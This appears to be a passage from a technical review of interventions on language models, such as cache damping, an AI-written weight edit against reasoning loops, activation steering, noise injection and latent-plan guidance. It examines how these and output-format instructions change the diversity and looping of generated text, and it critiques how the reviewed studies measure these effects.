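The intervention is better evidence, because RMR changes the value cache rather than changing the probabilities directly. It shows that persistent directions in the cache help sustain the collapse, but not that low dimension causes it. Damping may make it harder for the model to copy its earlier text, and the higher dimension may be a by-product. The success rates in the table also depend on the dimension itself. Du and Tanaka-Ishii counted exact loops under ordinary sampling, and comparing those counts with and without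 RMR would avoid this circularity.

A dimension above 8 doesn't guarantee good text either, given that shuffled words score above 10. The 2025 paper even suggests that a collapsed model could produce plausible but irrelevant text with a *high* dimension. (The threshold of 8 isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 6.5 for encyclopedia articles, because the two papers measured the slope over different ranges of distance.)

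Du and Tanaka-Ishii had two language models rate non-collapsed texts out of 10. For texts of 1,000 tokens, one judge gave an average coherence of 8.26 without RMR and 8.27 with it. The other judge, GPT-5-mini, gave averages of only 2.51 and 2.22 for how much new information the texts added. The rating instructions reserve scores below 3 for major failures such as loops and breakdown, so by this judge's standard many texts counted as non-collapsed but added little new information. The ratings cover only temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, where ordinary sampling is more stable, not the low-randomness settings in the first two rows of the table.

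The appendices extend the result beyond one prompt and one model. Qwen3-4B-Base continued 60 articles from the same encyclopedia of philosophy, with 96 continuations of 4,000 tokens each, at a temperature of 1.0. RMR kept the average dimension steady and, in most cases, well above that of ordinary sampling. It also helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Heidegger article. Nobody has yet tested it on dialogue, code or reasoning.

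The two instruction-tuned models were slightly less prone to collapse than the base model, even though post-training usually makes a model's answers more alike. Correlation dimension is measured on one text at a time, so it is closest to a measure of sample-level diversity. Comparing the continuations of each article with one another would show whether set-level diversity rises too.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit against looping

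Loops are especially harmful for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, does this in an optional thinking mode. In that mode, 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reached a limit of 32,768 tokens.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics without training it. Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's weights (0.016%), and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They present this as native editing of weights, but Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra could also write Python and run Qwen on up to 50 batches of text or practice problems.

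*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the procedure from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It made a steering vector from these in the usual way, as a difference of averages, and scaled it to length 1. This vector, the loop direction u, points from productive text towards looping text.

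Astra then edited the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19. Such a block adds a sum Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, where the vectors wⱼ are fixed columns of weights and the activations aⱼ depend on the current token. Astra changed selected columns as follows:

wⱼ ← wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

At α = 1, the column no longer adds anything along u. At α = 6, a column that used to add 1 unit along u subtracts 5 instead. The table gives accuracy on the practice problems Astra used during its search. Each row comes from a different batch, so small differences between rows mean little.

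| Columns changed in each layer | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 (final edit) | 6 | 55% |

An edit along a random direction scored only 12.5%.

Substituting the new columns into the sum shows that the edit adds su to the hidden state, where s = −α Σⱼ aⱼ(u·wⱼ) over the edited columns. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, therefore classify it as activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The push is strongest when the original columns would have added most in the direction of looping. For example, if two edited columns have components of 0.5 and 0.2 along u and activations of 1 and 2, they originally added 0.9 units along u. With α = 6, the edit adds −5.4. When both activations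 are zero, it adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own reasoning. Barry found a smaller advantage for Astra's texts. His method, which used optimisation to choose the columns and their changes, scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one taken from Qwen's own looping and productive text.

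Qwen's mathematics score rose mainly because it could now finish more of its answers. The share that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Its score on the instruction-following test IFEval also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once with each budget of test batches, so nobody knows how often it would find such a good edit. With 25 batches instead of 50, Qwen reached only 14.1%.

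Switching off Qwen's default thinking mode works about as well as the edit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44.0–51.7% without thinking, depending on how answers are counted. In another replication, the edit lowered the score without thinking by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). Steering the model away from looping seems to lower its score slightly when it wasn't going to loop.

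A correct answer has to depend on the problem, so the higher accuracy in thinking mode is indirect evidence that the final answers became more sensitive to the prompt, though these tests don't measure diversity.

Directions other than Astra's also reduce looping. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. This raised accuracy in thinking mode, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%. The training mostly changed one nearly constant coordinate in each of the first three layers, which in effect adds the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those coordinates.

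In Syed's tests, Astra's edit scored 52.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens but only 6.7% with a limit of about 4,000. The trained edit scored 39.5% at the shorter limit. When the two were combined, with the trained edit at half strength, they scored 62.2% at the longer limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. If a single direction caused all the looping, combining the edits should have helped much less.

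## Steering that is designed to widen output

Damping persistent directions helps keep a single text from repeating itself. Other edits to the model are designed to make several answers to the same prompt differ. They push parallel responses apart, add random noise to the hidden states, or strengthen weights that seem to matter for creative writing.

Studies of all these methods report gains in some measure of variety. Such a gain can come from a wider range of ideas, different wording or worse text. Raising the temperature is a much simpler way to increase variety, so a method that edits the model's internals should outperform it.

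### Pushing parallel responses apart

An ordinary steering vector pushes every response towards one concept. The method in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives each response its own vector. It is called STARS. The model writes N responses to a prompt at the same time, and at every token STARS takes their N current states at one layer and spreads them out. (Strictly, it edits the output of the layer's attention heads, just before the layer adds that output to the residual stream.)

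STARS measures spread by volume. Two states span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and N span the equivalent shape in N dimensions. If two responses have almost the same state, the shape is almost flat and its volume is close to zero. With the states as the columns of a matrix H and the steering vectors as the columns of V, the aim is to

maximise ln det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], subject to VᵀV = αI

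The matrix in square brackets contains the dot product of every pair of steered states, and its determinant is the squared volume. The constraint requires the steering vectors to be at right angles to each other and to have the same squared length, α. This prevents STARS from pushing two responses in the same direction.

Suppose two responses have the states (1,0) and (1,0.1), which span an area of 0.1. Adding (0,−0.5) to the first and (0.5,0) to the second moves them to (1,−0.5) and (1.5,0.1), which span an area of 0.85. The objective, which is the log of the squared area, rises from ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 to ln 0.7225 ≈ −0.3. The best pair of perpendicular vectors of this length would reach an area of 1.09.

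A larger volume doesn't always mean the states differ more. With two states, doubling the length of both quadruples the area they span but leaves the angle between them unchanged. The objective also doesn't measure meaning, so two well-separated states could still lead to the same sentence, or to nonsense.

### One step instead of a hundred

The researchers first solve this problem by gradient descent within the set of allowed matrices V, which mathematicians call a Stiefel manifold. A hundred iterations took between 1.2 and 4.3 seconds in their tests, far too long to repeat at every token. The fast version takes a single step:

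1. Choose N random directions at right angles to each other and to all the current states, and scale them to length √α. These are the columns of V₀.
2. Tilt each vector towards its own response's state by computing V₀ + ηH.
3. Replace the result with the nearest set of vectors that are again at right angles and of length √α.

The step size is η = Σsᵢ / (2Σsᵢ²), where sᵢ = σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + α) and σᵢ are the singular values of H. This version took 0.1 seconds or less and came within about 2% of the slow version's result.

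The fast version needs more than two dimensions, so we add two zero coordinates to each state in the example and keep the vectors at length 0.5. The random directions alone raise the area from 0.1 to 0.76, and the tilt raises it further to 0.95. The distance between the states rises from 0.10 to 0.71 with the random directions, and only to 0.72 when the tilt is added. In this case, almost all the separation comes from the random directions, while the tilt mostly lengthens the component the two states share.

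The researchers set α to a constant C times the square of H's largest singular value, which can make the steering vectors very large. For 20 nearly parallel states and C = 0.5, each vector is about three times as long as the state it moves. The models still worked with this setting in the attention output, but in the residual stream, only about a quarter of Gemma's answers in a programming test were free of syntax errors.

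### Different tests or tests that work

In that experiment, two small models wrote 20 tests for each program in a set. The main score was coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. The table gives results at a temperature of 1.0, with C = 0.5 for STARS. The mean-offset control pushes each state directly away from the average of all 20.

| Model and method | Tests with valid syntax | Tests that run | Coverage, 20 tests | Coverage, one test |
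|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B, sampling | 89.9% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, STARS | 79.8% | 3.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, sampling | 18.1% | 11.9% | 60.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, mean offset | 83.1% | 58.1% | 74.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, STARS | 72.2% | 41.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |

The gain comes mainly from more programs getting at least one working test. Most of it appears with just one test, so that part can't come from tests that exercise different parts of a program. (The single test is presumably one that runs, since Qwen couldn't otherwise reach 57.2% when only 11.9% of its tests run.) Variety among working tests also grew, since 19 further tests add 2.8 points of coverage for Qwen with sampling and 8.9 with STARS, but this accounts for a smaller part of the gain.

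Getting at least one working test also depends partly on diversity, because 20 attempts that all fail in the same way are no better than one. If Gemma's working tests were spread randomly over the programs, about 19% of programs would have at least one with sampling and 54% would with STARS. Coverage was 5% and 35%, which suggests that attempts at the same program still tend to succeed or fail together, but less so with STARS. In Qwen, the mean-offset control produced more working tests than STARS but covered fewer lines, so STARS did more than increase the number of working tests.

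Vectors in random directions did much worse than STARS, with coverage of 6.5% in Gemma and 71.7% in Qwen. This is surprising because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The paper doesn't report whether the random vectors were the same length as the STARS vectors, and a difference in length could explain much of the gap.

Raising the temperature alone wouldn't have given Gemma the coverage that STARS did. Ordinary sampling never covered more than 12.5% of lines at temperatures between 0.2 and 2.0, while STARS reached 40.0% at 0.4. The result for Qwen is less clear. Its coverage with ordinary sampling rose from 4.7% at 0.2 to 60.0% at 1.0, the highest temperature tested with this model, and might have kept rising.

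### Four ideas for each keyword

For scientific discovery, models proposed four research ideas for each of 118 keywords. GPT-4.1-mini rated the ideas out of 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity, and rated how much the four differed from each other. The table shows averages over three runs with Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Temperature and method | Originality | Feasibility | Clarity | Difference between ideas |
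|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, sampling | 5.83 | 6.05 | 6.26 | 2.60 |
| 0.2, STARS (C = 0.5) | 5.56 | 5.91 | 6.07 | 5.08 |
| 1.0, sampling | 6.01 | 5.90 | 6.15 | 5.27 |
| 1.0, STARS (C = 0.1) | 6.01 | 5.85 | 6.17 | 5.47 |
| 1.0, STARS (C = 0.5) | 5.75 | 5.88 | 6.05 | 5.75 |

At a temperature of 0.2, STARS nearly doubles the difference between ideas but lowers their originality. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without STARS increases the difference slightly more and also raises originality. At 1.0, the stronger setting of STARS still adds about half a point of difference but lowers originality by a quarter of a point. The weaker setting doesn't lower originality, but its 0.2-point gain in difference is close to the variation between runs. In a single run with Llama 3.2 3B, the stronger setting raised both scores slightly.

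The judge compared the problems that the ideas address, so the gain probably comes from more than rewording. For the keyword "periodic table", ordinary sampling produced four proposals for an interactive app. STARS produced one app, a system for predicting reactions, a periodic table of quantum states, and a scheme that uses the table's structure to map genetic variations to medical treatments. This is a selected example, and the last idea makes little sense.

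STARS can produce answers that sampling at ordinary temperatures can't. Asked to roll a die, Qwen 2.5 3B gave 2 and 3 a combined probability of 86% and almost never produced 1 or 6. With STARS at C = 7, every face had a probability of at least 3%, and the KL divergence from a fair die fell from 0.71 to 0.18. Flattening the probabilities that much with temperature alone would require a temperature of about 6, and ordinary text becomes incoherent well below that.

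### Smaller pushes on mathematics problems

Some of the same researchers applied a similar objective to mathematics in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, a paper for the artificial intelligence conference AAAI. Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues fix the length of each steering vector but don't require the vectors to be at right angles. They maximise ln det[I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)]. Adding the identity matrix I makes the determinant equal to 1 plus the sum of the squared volumes spanned by every non-empty subset of the states.

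For the states (1,0) and (1,0.1), the determinant is 3.02. The squared lengths of the two states contribute 1 and 1.01, while the squared area contributes only 0.01. This objective therefore rewards longer states even more than STARS does. The method also intervenes less. It computes new vectors only at tokens 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600, applies them at the last layer, and keeps them less than a tenth as long as the states.

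The experiments covered two versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B at five temperatures, and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct. On AIME24, a competition set, the models often solved more problems with steering than with sampling. But the set has only 30 problems, so one extra solution adds 3.3 percentage points. With the weaker of two steering strengths, the gain averaged over the five temperatures was between 0.0 and 1.2 points on MATH-500 and on the 675 problems of OlympiadBench.

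GPT-4.1-mini also counted the distinct approaches among the solutions to each problem. On the two larger sets, steering changed this count by no more than 0.02 on average, at either strength. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the count from 2.59 to 3.14 for the general model on MATH-500. The gains from steering look much larger on AIME24, but the count for ordinary sampling there was 3.37 at a temperature of 0.6, 6.17 at 0.4 and 2.97 at 0.2. Temperature is unlikely to cause such jumps, so the count may be unreliable. These results give little evidence that steering widens the range of solutions.

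### Random noise in children's stories

Noise also separates responses, so optimising the directions may not be necessary. Khalid and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the residual stream after selected layers while their five models wrote Arabic children's stories. They scaled the noise to about 17.5% of the length of a typical hidden state in each model. They drew new noise at every token, so it didn't push the text steadily in one direction as a fixed random vector would. They added no noise to the prompt's states and reduced the noise to zero as the story went on, so that the model could still follow its instructions.

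The table compares 50 stories without noise and 50 with it. GPT-5.3 rated quality out of 10. Violations are the average number of rules each story broke, out of seven. The rules include a 60-word limit, use of the present tense and vocabulary suitable for children. The reading grade is a separate estimate of the school year a story suits.

| Model | Vendi Score | Quality | Violations | Reading grade |
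|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 7.23 → 7.30 | 3.38 → 3.40 | 3 → 3 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 5.78 → 5.11 | 3.08 → 3.10 | 4 → 4 |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 7.97 → 8.33 | 2.86 → 2.90 | 3 → 3 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 8.08 → 6.97 | 2.74 → 3.20 | 2 → 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 4.64 → 3.67 | 3.16 → 3.94 | 4 → 5 |

ALLaM is the clearest success, because its stories became more varied without getting worse. The gains for AceGPT and Fanar are small, and the study doesn't test whether changes in the Vendi Score are statistically significant, though it does so for changes in quality and violations. Jais and Phi-4-mini had larger gains, but the quality of their stories fell, so some of the added variety may be due to worse writing. Phi-4-mini's stories also became harder to read. Word overlap between the stories hardly changed in AceGPT or Phi-4-mini, so their higher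 Vendi Scores aren't simply a matter of different wording.

Khalid and colleagues compared noise with sampling at a temperature of 1.8, limited either to the 40 most likely tokens or to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They excluded any condition in which at least 40% of stories collapsed into repetition or nonsense, because the remaining stories wouldn't be representative. This removed both high-temperature settings for AceGPT and Phi-4-mini, where between 50% and 84% of stories collapsed. No stories collapsed with noise in the residual stream. High temperature also reduced ALLaM's quality score to about 5 and Fanar's to about 4, and raised the reading level of their stories by two or three grades.

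In Jais, however, the high temperature of 1.8 worked well. With the 40-token limit, it raised the Vendi Score to 6.37 and left quality at 8.18, providing 70% of the gain from noise without the loss of quality. For the other models, 1.8 was clearly too high, but 1.2 or 1.4 might have matched gains as small as Fanar's. Khalid and colleagues didn't test any temperature between 1.0 and 1.8.

The effect of noise depends heavily on where it is added. Adding it to the attention output gave ALLaM a Vendi Score of 9.51, but quality fell to 2.55 and 28% of the stories collapsed, so broken text accounted for much of the measured diversity. A variant that adds more noise when the model's attention is concentrated on a few tokens, and less when it is spread out, prevented nearly all these collapses. However, it didn't always increase diversity, as Fanar's Vendi Score was 8.10 with this variant, lower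 than without noise.

### Strengthening weights for creativity

In *CreativityNeuro* (July 2026), Schapiro, Park and colleagues edit a model's weights instead of adding vectors. They run the model on ten creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and ten uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". For each set, they score every weight by multiplying its absolute value by the total size of the inputs it receives. They then take the weights that rank near the top only for the creative prompts and multiply them by 1 + α.

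Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a total input of 4 on the creative prompts and 1 on the others, so its scores are 2 and 0.5. If the cutoff is 1 for both sets, the method selects this weight, and α = 0.5 raises it to 0.75. Like Astra's edit against looping, this edit changes the hidden state by an amount that depends on the current input. It needs no examples of creative answers.

The edit was tuned for six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on a task that asks for ten nouns as unrelated as possible. The edited models' average score was at the 94.1st percentile of human scores. An ordinary steering vector (CAA), made from the models' own high- and low-scoring word lists, reached the 93.9th percentile, and creative prompts reached the 87.9th. Vocabulary entropy also rose by 0.59 nats with the edit and 0.40 nats with CAA, equivalent to using about 1.8 and 1.5 times as many equally common words.

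Schapiro and colleagues then had 720 people rate the models' answers on two other tasks, without further tuning. When the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the edit raised rated originality by an average of d = 0.36 and surprise by d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If ratings are roughly normal, a d of 0.36 means that a random rating from the higher group is above one from the lower group about 60% of the time. The originality gain was statistically significant in four of the six models, and the surprise gain in five. When the models invented a game show challenge, the edit raised originality by d = 0.40. The gains from CAA did not reliably carry over to either task.

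However, a model could earn high originality ratings by suggesting the same surprising use for a brick every time. To measure range, Schapiro and colleagues used an embedding model to compute the average similarity between a model's answers. On the unusual-uses task, CAA reduced this similarity by 6.6% and the weight edit reduced it by 2.4%. CAA therefore made the answers more varied without reliably making them more original to human raters. On the game show task, the edit had the larger effect, reducing similarity by 5.5% compared with 3.0% for CAA. These differences warrant some caution because average pairwise distance is a weak measure of diversity.

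The edit also had drawbacks. People rated the unusual uses as less useful. This is partly a normal trade-off, because the unedited models' more original answers were less useful too. One of the top-rated answers from an edited model was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 3.1 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues excluded weights that were important for MMLU questions from the edit, accuracy fell by another 0.7 points, so they couldn't separate originality from MMLU performance this way.

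The edit was compared with different temperatures and other sampling settings only on the noun task, where the edit did better. The human raters saw answers generated at a temperature of 1.0, so nobody knows whether a higher temperature would have impressed them as much as the edit did.

### Turning up creativity features

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares feature steering, temperature and prompting. Llama 3.3 70B listed uses for a brick and improvements to a stapler, and five language models rated the lists for the number, variety, originality and detail of their ideas. These ratings cover the range of ideas within one list, but not how much the lists differ from each other.

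Turning up three creativity features from a sparse autoencoder lowered the average rating by 0.23 for the brick and raised it by 0.45 for the stapler. A temperature of 1.0 made almost no difference to either, though that is a modest setting. Steering along a direction from a linear classifier had a stronger effect, raising the brick rating from about 4.0 to 8.2 as Fan and colleagues increased the target from 3 to 9. But GPT-5 both labelled the classifier's training examples and graded these results, so the direction may partly reflect what GPT-5 tends to rate highly.

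Asking the model to reason before answering raised the brick rating by 1.52, far more than turning up the creativity features did. For the stapler, asking it to reason first and giving it a creative persona together raised the rating by 0.59, slightly more than turning up the features did.

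## Guiding a latent plan compared with restricting the words

A model that forms a plan before choosing its words can be controlled at either stage. Steering the plan towards praise might leave the model free to praise in many ways, while steering every word might push it back to the same few adjectives. Experiments with small models give this idea some support, but they measured variety of wording, not of ideas.

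### How STAR-LDM forms a plan

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-LDM, a model built on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. STAR-LDM forms its plan by diffusion, starting from random noise and gradually removing the noise.

The plan is an embedding of text that doesn't exist yet. To train the model, the researchers split each text in two, embedded the second part as a vector z of 768 numbers, and mixed it with Gaussian noise ε:

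zₜ = αₜz + σₜε, where αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

The mixture carries the meaning of the second part when αₜ is close to 1 and is almost pure noise when αₜ is close to 0. The model learned to estimate the noise from the mixture and the first part of the text, and to write the second part using the mixture as a hint.

After training, the model responds to a prompt in three steps:

1. It reads the prompt and stops.
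2. It starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, over about 50 steps, until it has a plan.
3. It converts the plan into eight vectors, treats them as extra input after the prompt, and writes one token at a time as usual.

To steer the plan, the researchers trained a small classifier to estimate p(y|z), the probability that a plan has an attribute y such as positive sentiment. At each step of noise removal, they also move the plan in the direction that raises this probability, multiplied by a strength s. In effect, the model then draws its plans from a new distribution:

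pₛ(z) ∝ p(z) · p(y|z)^s

### How DExperts reweights each word

DExperts, the method that STAR-LDM competes with, leaves the hidden states alone and changes the probability of each next token. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the attribute they wanted (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, token w gets the probability

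P̃(w) ∝ P(w) · (P⁺(w) / P⁻(w))^α

Suppose the original model finds two tokens equally likely. The expert gives the first token four times the probability that the anti-expert does, and the second token half the probability that the anti-expert does. At α = 2, the tokens' relative weights become 16 and 0.25, so the first is 64 times as likely as the second.

The two formulas have the same form, so a large enough s or α concentrates the output in either method. But STAR-LDM applies its factor to the plan before writing any text, while DExperts applies its factor at every token.

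### Trigrams at equal control

Lovelace and colleagues compared STAR-LDM with DExperts on 1,000 neutral prompts for each task, with 10 continuations per prompt, and varied the strength of both methods. They measured diversity by counting the different trigrams (runs of three words) in each set of continuations, relative to its length. In their tests, STAR-LDM kept more distinct trigrams than DExperts while controlling sentiment and toxicity better. At strength s = 5, the toxicity of its output fell sharply while its trigram ratio stayed close to the base model's.

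*Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, DGLM, that used the same approach with a separate planning network and a simpler classifier. The table pairs DExperts with the DGLM settings that achieved similar control. The last column compares each method with its own unsteered model.

| Goal | Method | Level of control | Trigram ratio | Change |
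|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | DExperts | 2.2% of prompts got a toxic continuation | 0.842 | −0.011 |
| Less toxicity | DGLM, s = 5 | 2.5% of prompts got a toxic continuation | 0.865 | +0.003 |
| Negative sentiment | DExperts | 8.2% of texts positive | 0.837 | −0.024 |
| Negative sentiment | DGLM, s = 50 | 6.8% of texts positive | 0.852 | −0.016 |
| Positive sentiment | DExperts | 96.9% of texts positive | 0.850 | −0.011 |
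| Positive sentiment | DGLM, s = 20 | 96.5% of texts positive | 0.864 | −0.004 |
| Positive sentiment | DGLM, s = 50 | 96.6% of texts positive | 0.844 | −0.024 |
| Positive sentiment | DGLM, s = 100 | 98.0% of texts positive | 0.821 | −0.047 |

Steering the plan preserved slightly more variety of wording for toxicity and negative sentiment. For positive sentiment, the result depends on which DGLM setting is compared with DExperts. DGLM's wording was more varied than DExperts' at s = 20 and less varied at s = 50, although these two settings differ by only 0.1 percentage points in control.

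This is the most controlled comparison available between steering a plan and steering words, because the task is the same and the level of control is nearly the same. But the underlying models differ, because DGLM's text generator had extra training on web text. Comparing each method with its own baseline reduces the effect of this difference but doesn't fully remove it.

All of these differences are also small, partly because the measure has little room to vary. A continuation of 20 words contains 18 trigrams, so its ratio can't exceed 0.9 even if no trigram repeats, and unsteered GPT-2 already scores about 0.85. The text generator in the STAR-LDM experiments also used a repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely and so helps keep the ratio high.

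The design of a word-level method can matter more than the choice between guiding a plan and restricting words. Liu and colleagues also tested DExperts with the original model in place of the expert. In their detoxification test, this version lowered the trigram ratio from 0.85 to 0.73, while the full method lowered it only to 0.84. It also reduced toxicity less than the full method did. They attribute the loss to a weaker contrast between the original model and the anti-expert.

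### One idea in many wordings

A trigram ratio can make different ideas look alike. "I did not like the soup", "I did not like the waiter" and "I did not like the music" are three separate complaints, but only half of their trigrams are distinct.

Like other measures that count words, trigram ratios can also rate paraphrases as diverse, which probably favours steering the plan. If K is the plan, X the prompt and Z the text, the variety of answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

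H(Z|X) = I(K;Z|X) + H(Z|X,K)

The first term is the variety from having different plans, and the second is the variety of wording once the plan is fixed. Suppose a model has 16 equally likely plans, each with 100 equally likely wordings, and steering reduces the 16 plans to 2. The entropy falls from 7.4 to 5.3 nats, but ten sampled answers would all be different texts about 80% of the time. A measure of wording could therefore easily fail to show that only two plans remain.

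Steering should narrow the plans less when the goal is to avoid toxicity, which rules out only a few plans, than when it is to produce positive text, which favours the most positive plan. For example, four equally likely plans have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If the classifier rates three of them 99% likely to be non-toxic and the fourth 20%, steering at s = 10 removes the fourth and leaves the others equally likely, with an entropy of 1.10 nats. If it rates the four plans 95%, 70%, 50% and 20% likely to be positive, the same strength gives the first plan 95% of the probability, and the entropy falls to 0.20 nats.

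DGLM's results fit this account. Its trigram ratio rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.869, as the researchers strengthened the steering away from toxicity, but fell from 0.868 to 0.806 with the strongest steering towards positive sentiment. The positive texts also became easier for another language model to predict, with perplexity falling from 35.6 to 25.0. This would be expected if the texts were converging on generic praise, though nobody checked this.

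A plan doesn't by itself narrow the wording. DGLM can add noise to a finished plan, which makes the text generator rely on it less. On 5,000 passages of web text, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 45.9 with pure noise to 51.4 with a clean plan, while human text scored 58.4. Only the noise level changed, so this comparison is better controlled than the one with DExperts. Perplexity also rose, from 17.3 to 30.7, so some of the added variety could be lower-quality text. *LaDiR*, which applies latent diffusion to reasoning, steers plans towards variety directly, with guidance that spreads several lines of reasoning over different regions of the latent space.

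### Asking for JSON

Asking for an answer in a particular format can make answers more uniform without any edit to the hidden states. Parikh tested this with 31 short prompts in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (July 2026). Thirty were requests for a member of a category, such as a tree or a cheese, and the other was "Pick a word". Each model answered each prompt four times in plain chat and four times in each of five formats. In JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, an answer looks like {"word": "oak"}.

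Parikh scored each answer by how surprising it was given what the other models answered in the same format:

s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n(a) is how many times the other models gave answer a, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 43 models give 172 answers, 162 of them "oak", and there are 8 different answers in all. "Oak" then scores 0.14 bits, and an answer that no other model gave scores 7.5 bits. The average score in plain chat was 1.80 bits.

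The table shows how much this average changed for each format, counting only models that reliably produced it. The last column shows the share of answers to "Pick a word" that were "serendipity", the most common choice.

| Format | Change in surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% |
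| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The average drop of 0.22 bits means that a typical answer became about 16% more probable given the other models' answers. The change varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, but only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually, all towards the common answers.

JSON output mostly made already common answers more common. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer stayed the same. In the other three, the favourite in plain chat was weak, as with insects, where "butterfly" replaced "ant". Some models also had new favourites in JSON. Claude Fable 5 always named cerulean as a colour in JSON but never did in plain chat.

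These scores show that different models became more alike, but the range of answers from each model shrank only slightly. In four attempts at a prompt, the average model gave about 1.7 different answers in plain chat and 1.6 in JSON. Parikh takes this as evidence that providers weren't simply lowering the temperature for JSON requests. The study therefore found much less narrowing within each model than its title suggests.

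### Why the format matters

The JSON format doesn't rule out any of the words, since "gouda" fits between the quotation marks as well as "cheddar" does. Forcing models to follow the format also adds little. In the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when Parikh asked for JSON, and 1.53 when the software also enforced it. The drop must therefore come mostly from how the request changes the model's own probabilities rather than from restricting the words.

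Parikh's main explanation is training for tool use, which teaches models to answer in JSON and XML. Models mostly read YAML and CSV rather than write them, and those formats had no reliable effect across the 31 prompts. But YAML produced the highest share of "serendipity", so models may also have learned from ordinary data files that such fields usually contain standard values. Parikh has no firm explanation for why square brackets made answers more varied. Each format also had only one wording of the request, so the wording could explain some of the differences.

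The comparison between JSON and plain chat is well controlled because it used the same models and questions and changed only the instruction about the form of the answer. It shows that answers can become more uniform without a latent constraint. Comparing these results with the STAR-LDM results can only suggest that controlling form and controlling a plan have different effects, because the tasks, models and measures all differ.

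Other limits on the form of a reply have had little effect on the most common answers. In *The One-Word Census*, a larger study of 105 models, Parikh (2026) removed the instruction to reply with one word. "Oak" was the first tree named in 95% of the free replies, compared with 94% of the one-word replies. The exception was people's names. The most common painter was Picasso in one-word replies and Vincent van Gogh in free replies.

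Chat templates, which format the prompt rather than the answer, provide better evidence of narrowing within a single model. *The Price of Format* compared five instruction-tuned models with and without their templates on nine tasks. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 model-task pairs. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one dataset, the average embedding distance between ten answers to the same prompt was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones restored only a little of the lost diversity.
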